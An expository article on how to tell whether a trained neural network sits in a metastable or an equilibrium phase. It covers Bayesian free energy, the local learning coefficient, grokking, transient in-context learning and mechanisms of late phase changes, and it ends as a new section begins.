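# How to tell whether a trained neural network is in a metastable or an equilibrium phase

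## What does it mean for a trained network to be metastable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by measuring how badly it does on a set of examples (the loss) and changing the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. They usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates how to change the weights at each step from a small random batch of the examples. Because the batches differ, the loss tends to fall but fluctuates from step to step. Eventually the loss curve flattens and the engineers stop training.

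A flat training curve doesn't show whether the network would have stayed where it is with more training. The network may be metastable, meaning that it has settled into one way of solving its task, another way ranks better by a stated measure, and something between the two keeps it from switching for a long time. Neural network researchers borrowed the terms "metastable" and "equilibrium" from physics. Diamond, for example, is metastable at room pressure. Graphite has a lower free energy and is the equilibrium form, but diamond in practice never turns into graphite because its atoms would have to pass through much more energetic arrangements. Grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, looks like an escape from a metastable state.

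This definition makes one claim about how solutions rank and another about time. We can determine the ranking statistically, without tracking how the network changes, but the claim about time depends on the training procedure. The best available theory covers the ranking in some detail but has little on time, which makes the question in the title harder to answer than it seems.

Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss is the height of the ground at that point. A phase is a region of this space whose networks all solve the task in the same way, for instance by memorizing the examples or by applying a general rule. A solution is one particular set of trained weights, and a single phase contains a vast number of them. A barrier is the rise that a network has to cross to get from one phase to another. It can be a ridge in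 the loss, or a level passage so narrow that a network moving at random takes a long time to find it. In the second case, the free energy rises even though the loss does not.

### The posterior and the free energy

The ranking comes from Bayesian statistics. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and updates it on n training examples. The result is the posterior:

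posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−n·L(w))

The weights are w, and L(w) is the average loss per example, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example. The free energy F of a phase is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight of its points, before normalization. If one phase has a free energy 5 units below another's, the posterior favors it by e⁵, or about 150 to 1. Gaps grow with n, so one phase usually holds nearly all of the posterior probability. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which divides weight space into phases in this way, states formally that the phase with the lowest free energy determines the free energy of the whole space, with exponentially small contributions from the rest.

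The equilibrium phase is the one with the lowest free energy for a given amount of data, temperature (the amount of noise relative to the loss) and regularization (any penalty on the weights). A phase is metastable if the network stays in it for a long time even though another phase has lower free energy.

Nobody can compute F exactly for a real network, because the sum runs over too many points. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights can vary without changing the output, supplies an approximation for large n. In its local form, for a phase whose best point is w*, it reads:

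F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n + c

The logarithm is the natural one. The first term is the cost of fitting badly, and it grows in proportion to the data. The second is the cost of complexity. Its coefficient λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and it grows only with the logarithm of the data. The constant c collects whatever does not grow, chiefly how much prior probability the phase had to begin with. (The full expansion also has a small term in log log n, which people commonly fold into c.)

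The posterior can therefore favor a phase with few constraints and a mediocre loss while data are scarce, then shift to a more exact and more complex phase once n is large enough for the first term to dominate. When two phases fit equally well, the first term cancels and the posterior favors the phase with the lower LLC, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. The odds are then roughly n raised to the difference in LLC, so at n = 1,000 a difference of 1.5 gives odds of about 30,000 to 1.

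*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the exact identity behind this approximation. The free energy equals the average of n·L over the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the amount of information needed from the data to narrow down the weights. The λ·log n term is mostly this divergence.

### The local learning coefficient

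Near a minimum w*, the set of weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance ε has a volume that shrinks as a power of ε. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC, λ, as the exponent. With λ = 7, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 128; with λ = 8.5, it divides it by about 360. When the LLC is low, the loss hardly changes across a large volume of weights near the solution, and researchers call such a solution more degenerate, or simpler.

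For the two-weight loss L = w₁² + w₂², the set with loss below ε is a disc with area proportional to ε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. For L = w₁²·w₂⁴, the set stretches far out along both axes, and Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, the mathematician gave a rule for the simple cases. If the loss near the minimum looks like a sum of squares in some of the weights, the LLC is half the number of squares, and the other weights add nothing to it.

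The volume also explains the λ·log n term in the free energy. The posterior weights a point with excess loss ε by a factor exp(−nε), so only points with an excess up to about 1/n contribute much. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant.

For a network of any size one has to estimate λ by sampling. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights w* and draw weights from a distribution around them:

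p(w) ∝ exp(−n·β·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

As before, n is the number of training examples and L(w) the average loss on them. The inverse temperature β scales the loss: a small β makes the distribution hot, so that the samples wander to places with higher loss. The last part is a spring. |w − w*|² is the squared distance from the trained weights and γ, the localization strength, is the stiffness with which the spring pulls the samples back, a choice on which the estimate can depend. The estimate is then

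λ̂ = n·β × (mean loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the term in brackets is small and so is the estimate. A short calculation shows why the estimate equals λ. When the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

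This works for a range of β, as long as the spring is weak enough not to interfere. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, which goes back to Watanabe. With this choice, the mean of n·L over the samples is n·L(w*) + λ·log n, which is the free energy to leading order. Other values are also common. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that the sampler often behaves better at them, and cites a theorem of Watanabe's that allows β to be any constant multiple of 1/log n.

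The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, adds the pull of the spring, and adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size. We discard an initial stretch of steps and average the loss over the rest. This takes about as much compute as the same number of training steps.

Lau and colleagues checked estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and whose true learning coefficient is known from theory. The estimates tracked the true values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that differ in only one respect. The sampler has no general guarantee of convergence, so the successful checks are evidence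 only about the networks tested. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of such samplers, shows that the usual convergence proofs assume a growth condition on the gradient that fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer, the ones whose loss is degenerate.

### A network that is in equilibrium at one n and metastable at another

The clearest worked example is a small autoencoder studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). It compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one of the six inputs is nonzero in each training example. Each input has an arrow in the plane (a column of the weight matrix) and a bias, a number that the network adds to the output. Good solutions spread the arrows out so that they interfere with each other as little as possible, and the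 tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

In the 5-gon, five arrows form a regular pentagon. The sixth input has no arrow, and the network outputs zero for it. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have an arrow, so the arrows are more crowded. The loss is 0.06874 for the 5-gon and 0.04819 for the 6-gon. Most of the 5-gon's loss, about 0.056, comes from ignoring the sixth input.

Each LLC here is half the number of directions in weight space that affect the loss. The network has 18 weights, twelve for the arrows and six biases. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions matter in the 6-gon and its LLC is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary freely (within limits), which removes three more directions. That leaves 14, for an LLC of 7.

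At n = 200, the first two terms of the formula add up to 200 × 0.06874 + 7 × log 200 = 50.8 for the 5-gon and 54.7 for the 6-gon, so the posterior odds favor the 5-gon by nearly 50 to 1. At n = 1,000, they add up to 117.1 for the 5-gon and 106.9 for the 6-gon, and the odds favor the 6-gon by more than 20,000 to 1. The two sums are equal near n = 445.

The 5-gon has the same weights, loss and LLC in both calculations. It is the equilibrium phase with 200 examples but not with 1,000. A network that remains in it with 1,000 examples is metastable if it takes a long time to leave.

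Leaving a metastable phase does seem to take a long time. Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a 4-gon and 400 others from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. They saw the loss settle on one polygon's plateau after another, but they never saw a 5-gon turn into a 6-gon. They say this change may still happen with a low probability per step. They also suggest that a switch in the posterior might have no counterpart in training because the two phases are far apart or separated by high barriers.

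They did observe the switch in the posterior itself. They drew samples for ten random datasets at each n, using a Markov chain method that does not rely on the free energy formula, and sorted each sample by the number of arrows on its outer edge and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. Below about n = 400 the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the curves there.

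The two-term crossing at 445 is well short of that, and the gap shows how much the constant c can matter. Chen and colleagues approximated c using only the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, which contributes half the squared length of a solution's weight vector. That is 6.38 for the 6-gon and at least 3.62 for the 5-gon, whose arrows are shorter and whose spare bias may be zero. The difference of 2.75 delays the crossing from 445 to 601, at the lower edge of the observed range. By the same arithmetic, halving the prior's standard deviation would quadruple the difference and push the crossing to about 1,040. This is roughly equivalent to strengthening weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, so any statement about equilibrium should specify the regularization.

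The agreement at 601 is a little closer than we should expect from this approximation, because its constant leaves out the width of each phase in the directions that do matter. The constant has the most effect when n is small, so crossings at a few dozen examples depend heavily on a term nobody knows well.

### The factor of one half

In this example, Chen and colleagues define the network's probability model as exp(−½·|x − f(x)|²), up to a normalizing factor, where x is the input and f(x) the reconstruction. The negative log-probability is then half the squared error, but the loss they tabulate is the whole squared error. One can check this on a network that always outputs zero. Its average squared error is the average of the square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is 1/3, and their formula for the loss also gives 1/3.

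The free energy formula uses the negative log-probability, so if the posterior contains the ½, every loss in the calculation above is twice too large. Halving the losses moves the crossing but does not change the LLCs, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its scaling exponent.

| Loss used in the formula | Two terms only | With the prior constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as tabulated | about 445 | 601 |
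| Half the squared error, as in the stated probability model | about 1,010 | about 1,317 |

The observed range of 600 to 700 fits the top row. Most likely, the sampling code also left out the ½, so theory and experiment refer to the same posterior and the only error is in the write-up. But the paper describes sampling from the likelihood with the ½ included. If the code did that, the formula's prediction of the transition is off by a factor of two, and the match at 601 is a coincidence. We would need to see the code to know which explanation is right.

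The factor in front of the loss has little effect on the theory's general prediction that the simpler phase gives way to the more accurate one as data accumulate, but it can change the verdict on a particular network. At n = 1,000, where the SGD runs took place, the tabulated loss puts the 6-gon ahead by 10.2 units, which makes a trained 5-gon metastable. With half that loss, the two phases are level to within 0.1 and the prior constant puts the 5-gon ahead, so the same network is in the equilibrium phase.

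### Equilibrium with respect to what?

That factor is equivalent to the inverse temperature β. Halving the loss is the same as setting β to ½ in the posterior, and nothing in the network itself fixes β. A tempered posterior, in which β differs from 1, behaves approximately like an ordinary posterior with nβ examples instead of n. People estimate the LLC with β far from 1. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/log n, the effective number of examples is about 145.

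| Reference at n = 1,000 (first two terms) | 5-gon | 6-gon | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, tabulated loss | 117.1 | 106.9 | 6-gon |
| Posterior, half the loss (β = ½) | 82.7 | 82.8 | 5-gon, barely |
| Tempered posterior, β = 1/log n | 44.8 | 49.3 | 5-gon |

An LLC estimate for a 6-gon at n = 1,000 therefore uses samples that the spring, along with any barrier, keeps near the 6-gon, even though the distribution without the spring favors a 5-gon. This restriction is deliberate, because the purpose is to learn the shape of the loss landscape around w*. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) makes the restriction explicit by treating the neighborhood of each training checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as its own small Bayesian model. But an LLC estimate alone can't determine which phase is in equilibrium at β = 1. That also requires the losses,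 the constants and a rival phase to compare with.

The third possible reference is SGD's own long-run distribution, meaning where the weights would be found, and how often, if training continued indefinitely at the same settings. This is arguably the most relevant reference for an engineer who wants to know whether more training will change the network, but it has the weakest theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes singular learning theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to stages in SGD training. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification so far. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks his fellow mathematicians which of the many algorithms that would fit the data training picks.

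*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats SGD with a constant learning rate (step size) as a physical system at a fixed temperature. It hypothesizes that SGD minimizes U − T·S, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy, or spread, of the weights, and T is an effective temperature that rises with the learning rate. With a flat prior, the Bayesian free energy has the same form. Dividing the identity given earlier by n gives U − S/n plus a constant, so the ordinary posterior is the case T = 1/n.

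However, the two temperatures depend on different things. A common estimate makes SGD's temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so collecting more data would lower the posterior's temperature without changing SGD's. Researchers also disagree about how to measure SGD's temperature. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists alternatives, including the average kinetic energy of the individual weights, which gives each layer its own temperature and depends on the training settings in a more complicated way.

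Some evidence supports the analogy. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLCs, meaning simpler solutions, although the training loss reached zero in most of the runs. Higher learning rates and smaller batches correspond to a higher temperature, and a hotter posterior also favors simpler solutions.

The analogy fails because SGD's noise, which comes from the differences between batches, is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017), Chaudhari and Soatto showed that SGD's steady state follows a potential that equals the loss only when the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise the most likely paths are closed loops, so the weights keep circulating. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle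 Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a flat direction. The difference between SGD and the Bayesian posterior is greatest in the exactly solved model of *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). There, SGD ends up on a one-dimensional line in a high-dimensional space while the posterior spreads over the whole space, so the standard measure of divergence between the two distributions is infinite. This model is simplified, and the difference may be less extreme in real networks.

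*Almost Bayesian* (2025) argues that SGD's distribution resembles a posterior reweighted by how easily training can reach each region, so a phase with a large share of the posterior may have almost no probability under SGD.

Chen and colleagues saw SGD move from the 5-gon to a variant they call 5⁺, in which the network outputs a small constant for the sixth input instead of zero. The loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.06180, but the LLC rises from 7 to 8.5 because the spare arrow and its bias are no longer free to vary. At n = 1,000, the first two terms of the free energy sum to 120.5 for the 5⁺-gon and 117.1 for the 5-gon. By the same formula, the posterior should not prefer the 5⁺-gon until n is about 1,600. If the constant terms are about equal, as the prior estimates suggest, SGD lowered the loss but raised the free energy.

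This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds only that for every transition SGD makes, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size n. Here the posterior makes it at a larger n than the run used. SGD can therefore move to a phase that is not the equilibrium phase for the data at hand.

An engineer may sometimes prefer a phase other than the equilibrium one. The binary perceptron, a single-layer classifier whose weights can only be +1 or −1, is a standard test case in statistical physics. As *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) recounts, the solutions that dominate its equilibrium are exponentially more numerous than the others, but they are far apart, and training algorithms hardly ever find them. The algorithms instead find dense clusters that make up a negligible fraction of all solutions. The solutions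 in these clusters make markedly fewer errors on new data.

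## Which networks have left a solution late in training, and how?

Several kinds of small transformer, the type of network behind language models, have switched from one way of solving a task to another long after training looked finished. A useful test for metastability should identify these networks before they switch. But the switches seem to have different causes, and some of the networks may not have been metastable.

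### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in the tables of arithmetic operations such as division modulo 97. The network receives each number only as an abstract symbol and has to predict the entries left out of training. When trained on half of the division table, it memorized nearly all the training entries in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out entries hardly moved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

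The delay before generalization depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table for composing permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training, and adding noise also helped. Networks trained on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. Those runs can't show whether the memorizing solution was permanent or the training was too short.

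Grokking is a convenient test case because the training set stays the same throughout, so the ranking of the phases can't change during the run. Both solutions fit the training data, so if the general rule has the lower LLC, it also has the lower free energy from the start, ignoring the constant term in the formula. It is still unclear why the network stayed in the memorizing solution for so long.

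### In-context learning that fades

More training can also make a network lose a general ability. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that a network can solve either in context or from memory. Each input has eight labeled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also keeps its label throughout training, so the network can memorize the labels instead.

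Singh and colleagues tested for copying with inputs whose labels they had randomly reassigned, and for memory with inputs that contained no matching character. Copying appeared first and then faded while memory slowly improved, and the training loss kept falling throughout. Earlier experiments with the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, and copying had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million steps.

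Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. A larger set of characters made the decline more gradual, and a penalty on the squared size of the weights seemed to prevent it, at least up to a certain strength. The effect of the penalty fits the free energy picture, in which regularization helps determine the equilibrium phase. But the steady fall in training loss suggests the network was moving down a gentle slope, with no barrier to cross. The two seeds in each experiment also behaved alike, which would be unexpected if the decline depended on a rare event, though two is a very small sample.

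### A general rule that gives way to a memorized list

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar change in a setting where both solutions have exact formulas. Each training sequence has a "task", a list t of eight numbers that the transformer is not shown. The sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus some noise. The transformer, which has 2.65 million weights, has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed pool of M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 across runs. In one further run, every sequence has a new task.

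One solution is ridge regression, which estimates t from the pairs seen so far with a mild pull toward zero. It works equally well on tasks outside the pool. The other is to learn the pool and average its M tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs so far. Carroll and colleagues call this dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does badly on new tasks.

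Networks trained on pools of 16 to 128 tasks first came to resemble ridge regression and then changed to dMMSE. The change shows in their loss on tasks from outside the pool, which fell and then rose. In runs of 150,000 steps, this loss was lowest at step 2,570 for 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for 128. Networks with very small pools went straight to dMMSE. Those with 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge, and those with 182 or 256 ended up in between.

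Carroll and colleagues explain the order by a tradeoff between loss and LLC. When the network moves from ridge to dMMSE, the loss goes down and, for all but the smallest pools, the LLC goes up. If the smaller terms of the free energy formula cancel, the posterior switches from ridge to dMMSE when

n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

If dMMSE has an LLC 10 units higher than the other solution and a loss 0.01 lower, the posterior switches to it at about 9,100 examples. If its loss is only 0.001 lower, the posterior switches at about 117,000. A larger pool brings the two solutions' losses closer together, so the switch should come later, as it did in training.

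The measurements broadly fit this account. The loss gap between the two exact formulas shrinks as M grows. The estimated LLC of the networks that ended at dMMSE rises with M and passes that of the ridge network at about the pool size where runs begin to detour through ridge. But the LLC of dMMSE unexpectedly stops rising above M = 32, where Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks only partly implement dMMSE. They estimated the LLC of ridge from a network trained on unlimited tasks, because the ridge-like stage of the other runs doesn't last. They also found that the sampling chains used to estimate the LLC of dMMSE had not fully settled at the final checkpoints of small-pool runs.

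They also estimated the LLC during training. For some of the smaller intermediate pools, it spiked around the time the network turned away from ridge, as the account predicts. For larger pools it showed no clear spike, possibly because every network's LLC was declining at that stage for other reasons. All the runs started from the same initial weights. The learning rate was still climbing when the networks changed, and reached its maximum at step 50,000, so the timing may reflect the schedule as well as the pool.

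It is unclear whether the ridge stage was metastable, because nobody knows precisely enough when the posterior leaves ridge for these networks. Each batch contained new sequences, so the amount of data grew during the run, and the phase favored by the posterior could change as it grew. A network that left ridge as soon as the posterior did was in the equilibrium phase until then, and it was metastable only if it stayed in ridge after the posterior had left.

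The networks that never left ridge are the more interesting candidates for metastability. In the Bayesian account, the posterior should eventually favor dMMSE for any finite pool of tasks. These networks saw about 154 million sequences. If we count each sequence as an example, even an LLC difference of 1,000 would keep ridge ahead only if the loss gap per sequence were below about 0.0001. With 362 tasks, the gap between the exact formulas is almost certainly larger, because a few input-output pairs are enough to tell the tasks apart. So the transformer either can't represent such a large pool accurately or is stuck at ridge.

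Carroll and colleagues consider both possibilities but don't settle the matter. Smaller transformers switch to ridge at slightly smaller pools, which suggests capacity plays some part. They also point to a related experiment in which many internal weights collapsed toward zero at a similar stage of training, which could make later changes harder.

### Crossing a barrier

In the strict sense, metastability requires a barrier. The standard model is Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the continuous process that SGLD approximates. If leaving a region requires crossing a ridge of height h, the average time to escape is proportional to exp(h/T), so a ridge with h = 10T multiplies the wait by about 22,000.

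The shape of the region also matters. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) extends the classical formula for this waiting time to degenerate minima, and finds that the LLC determines a power of the temperature in it. A volume argument shows where the power comes from. The waiting time is roughly the probability mass inside the region divided by the flow over the pass. The mass inside is proportional to T^λ, where λ is the LLC, and the flow over an ordinary pass to T^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. This gives

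waiting time ∝ T^(λ − d/2) × exp(h/T)

The multiplicity, a whole number that accompanies the LLC and produces the log log n term in the free energy, also adds a logarithmic correction. At T = 0.01, a region with an LLC of 7 holds the weights about 1,000 times longer than one with an LLC of 8.5, if the ridges are the same height and other constants are equal. Simpler solutions are harder to leave because the weights have more room to move around in before they reach a way out.

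Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a first-order transition, the kind that produces barriers. In such a transition, as when water boils, two states exist on both sides of the transition point, and which one is more stable switches there. They analyzed two networks with one hidden layer. One learns a function with a linear and a cubic part from a "teacher" with known weights, and the other learns modular addition.

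In the teacher model, their order parameter (a measured quantity that differs between phases) is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's. They derived the posterior probability of each overlap. Its negative logarithm is d, now the number of inputs, times a function that does not depend on d. With much noise or little data, this function is lowest at zero overlap, where the neuron is not aligned with the teacher. At a critical setting, minima near +1 and −1 become as low as the one at zero. Some neurons then align with the teacher while the rest remain unaligned, much as droplets form in a vapor.

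To test this, they trained 200 networks with Langevin dynamics, varying the seed and the data, until they judged that the networks had reached equilibrium. Their smallest model had 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled the model up, a sharp transition developed at a noise variance of about 0.18, below which the networks began to learn the cubic part. The measured distribution of overlaps matched the theory well, though less closely near the transition.

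In this theory, the negative log probability is proportional to d, so any barrier between its minima is too, and the time a neuron needs to cross it should grow exponentially with d. But Rubin and colleagues didn't measure waiting times. They changed the noise and let the networks equilibrate at each setting, so their transition happens as a function of noise, data or width. Their main approximation also removes the gap between training and test error, and the modular addition model trains on the whole table. Their result is therefore good evidence for a first-order transition in what the neurons learn, but weaker evidence that a memorizing transformer has to cross a barrier before it generalizes.

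### Drifting along a valley

A large network usually has a connected set of weight settings with zero training loss. It can move along this set for a long time without crossing a barrier or changing its training loss, though its test accuracy may change.

Weight decay alone can cause such a drift, even without noise. When the decay strength μ is small, gradient descent with small steps first behaves almost as if there were no decay, and reaches a set of weight configurations where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order 1/μ, the weights start to move noticeably along this set in the direction that makes them smaller.

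The timing can be worked out for a loss with two weights, L = (w₁·w₂ − 1)², which is zero along the curve w₁·w₂ = 1. Suppose the first stage ends at w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.05. Weight decay at rate μ then moves the weights along the curve toward (1, 1), and they come within about 10% of it after a time of 3.5/μ. Halving μ doubles this time. The squared length of the weight vector falls from about 400 to 2, while the loss stays close to zero. If only the solutions with small weights generalize, test accuracy jumps late in training, which is called grokking.

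This could explain why weight decay had such a large effect in Power and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't explain their best-known run, which took a million steps on a division table, because they trained that network without weight decay.

Noise can also move the weights along the zero-loss set. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied Langevin dynamics on this set at small learning rates. Larsson divided the set into pieces by LLC and derived a candidate for the limiting motion, in which the weights move to pieces with lower and lower LLC until they reach the lowest one they can without leaving zero loss.

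The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ illustrates the mechanism. It is zero on both axes, with an LLC of 1/2 on the w₂-axis, where it rises as w₁², and 1/4 on the w₁-axis, where it rises as w₂⁴. Weights that start on the w₂-axis are in a valley whose width at a given loss is proportional to 1/w₂², so it widens toward the origin. Random kicks move the weights toward the origin more often than away from it, which amounts to an average pull of strength 2/w₂ that grows as they approach. Once there, they pass to the w₁-axis and stay on it.

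In this example the average travel time grows with the square of the starting distance. Larsson's time unit corresponds to 1/η² training steps, where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate should quadruple the number of steps. He hasn't proved that the dynamics converge to this limit. His result also assumes a smooth (analytic) loss and noise equally strong in all directions, unlike SGD's noise. He notes that the standard mathematical theory of metastability doesn't cover his setup. Weight decay would add a second pull along the set, toward smaller weights.

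A network at the end of such a path may still be metastable, because a disconnected part of the zero-loss set could have a lower LLC.

Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, applied a similar idea to the results of Power and colleagues. He treats memorization as a directed descent, in which the distance traveled is proportional to the number of steps, and grokking as a random walk on the zero-loss set, in which it grows only as the square root. If the two distances are about equal, the number of steps to grok should be the square of the number to memorize. This fits the rounded figures of 1,000 steps to memorize and 1,000,000 to grok, but that is only one pair of numbers, and the assumption that the distances are about equal is unsupported. With weight decay, many of Power and colleagues' networks generalized within 100,000 steps, which the squaring rule doesn't predict.

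Kozyrev also explains why grokking takes longer with less data. Each training example rules out part of the zero-loss set, so with fewer examples the set of memorizing solutions is larger and the walk takes exponentially longer to reach the general one. This is a free-energy barrier with no rise in the loss, so a network behind it would be metastable in the strict sense. The dependence on data agrees with what Power and colleagues saw, but researchers who directly measured the entropy of grokking networks found no such barrier.

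### Lingering near a saddle point

At a saddle point the loss has no slope, but it curves downward in at least one direction. Weights close to it move very slowly at first. If δ is their initial displacement in the downward direction, it grows as δ·exp(a·t), where the rate a depends on the curvature. They leave the neighborhood, of size r, after a time

t = (1/a) × log(r/δ)

With a = 0.01 per step and δ a millionth of r, this takes about 1,400 steps. A displacement a million times smaller only doubles the wait. The wait at a saddle grows only logarithmically as the displacement shrinks, whereas at a barrier a modest drop in temperature can lengthen the wait enormously. A saddle with very weak downward curvature can delay a network for a long time, but the network isn't metastable, because it can leave by going downhill the whole way.

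Carroll and colleagues point out that deep linear networks and some other models learn in stages, from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. In deep linear networks, saddle points separate the stages. Their own ridge stage could be similar. Nobody has shown that the ridge-like weights are a local minimum of the loss for a finite pool, and the networks passed through the stage without stalling for long.

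### Is grokking a true transition?

A sudden change in one network can't show whether there is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Every transition in a finite system is somewhat blurred, so physicists compare systems of different sizes. A true transition becomes sharper without limit as the system grows, whereas a smooth crossover stays blurred.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to addition modulo a prime p, using p as the system size and keeping the transformer and its training settings fixed. They took the network's internal activations on held-out inputs, divided the variance along the five strongest directions by the variance along all the others, and used the logarithm of this ratio as the order parameter. The ratio is large when a few patterns dominate the network's representation. They trained 50 seeds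 for each combination of 13 primes, from 53 to 251, and 10 training fractions (the share of the addition table in the training set). A second round used six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions.

The order parameter rose more steeply with the training fraction when p was larger. Bi and colleagues computed the Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where m is the order parameter and the brackets average over seeds. At a transition the distribution of m should have the same shape at every size, so the curves for different primes should cross at one training fraction. They crossed close together, near 0.39 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

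They also compared two formulas for the peak variance between seeds, one that grows without limit as p increases and one that levels off, as in a smooth crossover. The fit favored unlimited growth, by a difference in the Akaike information criterion (a standard score for comparing models) of 11.4 in the first round and 16.8 in the second. These differences correspond to relative likelihoods of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1. They look less decisive because each prime supplies a single peak, so the second fit has only six points, and because Bi and colleagues tried only one formula for a crossover.

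Another problem is that training ended after at most 40,000 steps, and the order parameter is an average over roughly the last 1,000. A network that would have grokked at step 60,000 counts as not grokking. In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, one percentage point of data changed the time to grok by 40 to 50%, so doubling the step limit would move such a boundary by only about two percentage points. A fixed limit could therefore produce a fairly sharp boundary by itself. Repeating the test with several step limits would show how much of the boundary is due to the cutoff.

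Whether the transition is first-order matters most for metastability, because a first-order transition has two competing states with a barrier between them. The evidence is mixed, and Bi and colleagues leave the question open. At the two largest primes, the Binder cumulant dipped below zero, which hints at a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the seeds near the boundary into two groups, memorizing and generalizing, and they found a distribution with a single hump.

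The mechanisms should leave different traces in training data. The table treats the two kinds of drift separately because they depend on different settings.

| Way of leaving | Time before the change | Differences between seeds | What happens to the loss and the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a barrier | Grows exponentially as the noise falls | Large: the standard deviation is about equal to the mean | Loss level for a long time, then a sudden switch, with a brief rise if the barrier is in the loss |
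| Drift from weight decay | Proportional to 1/μ, even without noise | Small, if the runs start the drift at similar weights | Loss nearly level; weights shrink steadily |
| Drift from noise | Roughly proportional to 1/η² | Moderate, as in a random walk with a pull | Loss nearly level; LLC falls |
| Lingering near a saddle point | Grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ | Small | Loss level, then falls without rising first |

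## Do local learning coefficients from different seeds and training lengths reveal a metastable solution?

The traces in that table appear only once a network has started to move. To check a finished network before then, one can compare it with other runs of the same training. A longer run, or one with a different seed, sometimes ends in a different phase. If that phase has a lower free energy, the finished network may be metastable.

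The test has five steps:

1. Train the network from many seeds and stop the runs at several lengths, for example after 100,000, 300,000 and 1,000,000 steps.
2. Sort the end states into groups by behavior, using inputs on which the candidate solutions give different answers. Training accuracy won't separate a network that memorized the examples from one that learned the rule, because both score 100%.
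3. Measure the loss and estimate the LLC for each group.
4. Compute n × loss + LLC × log n for each group and rank the results.
5. Call a network metastable if another group ranks lower.

### A worked ranking

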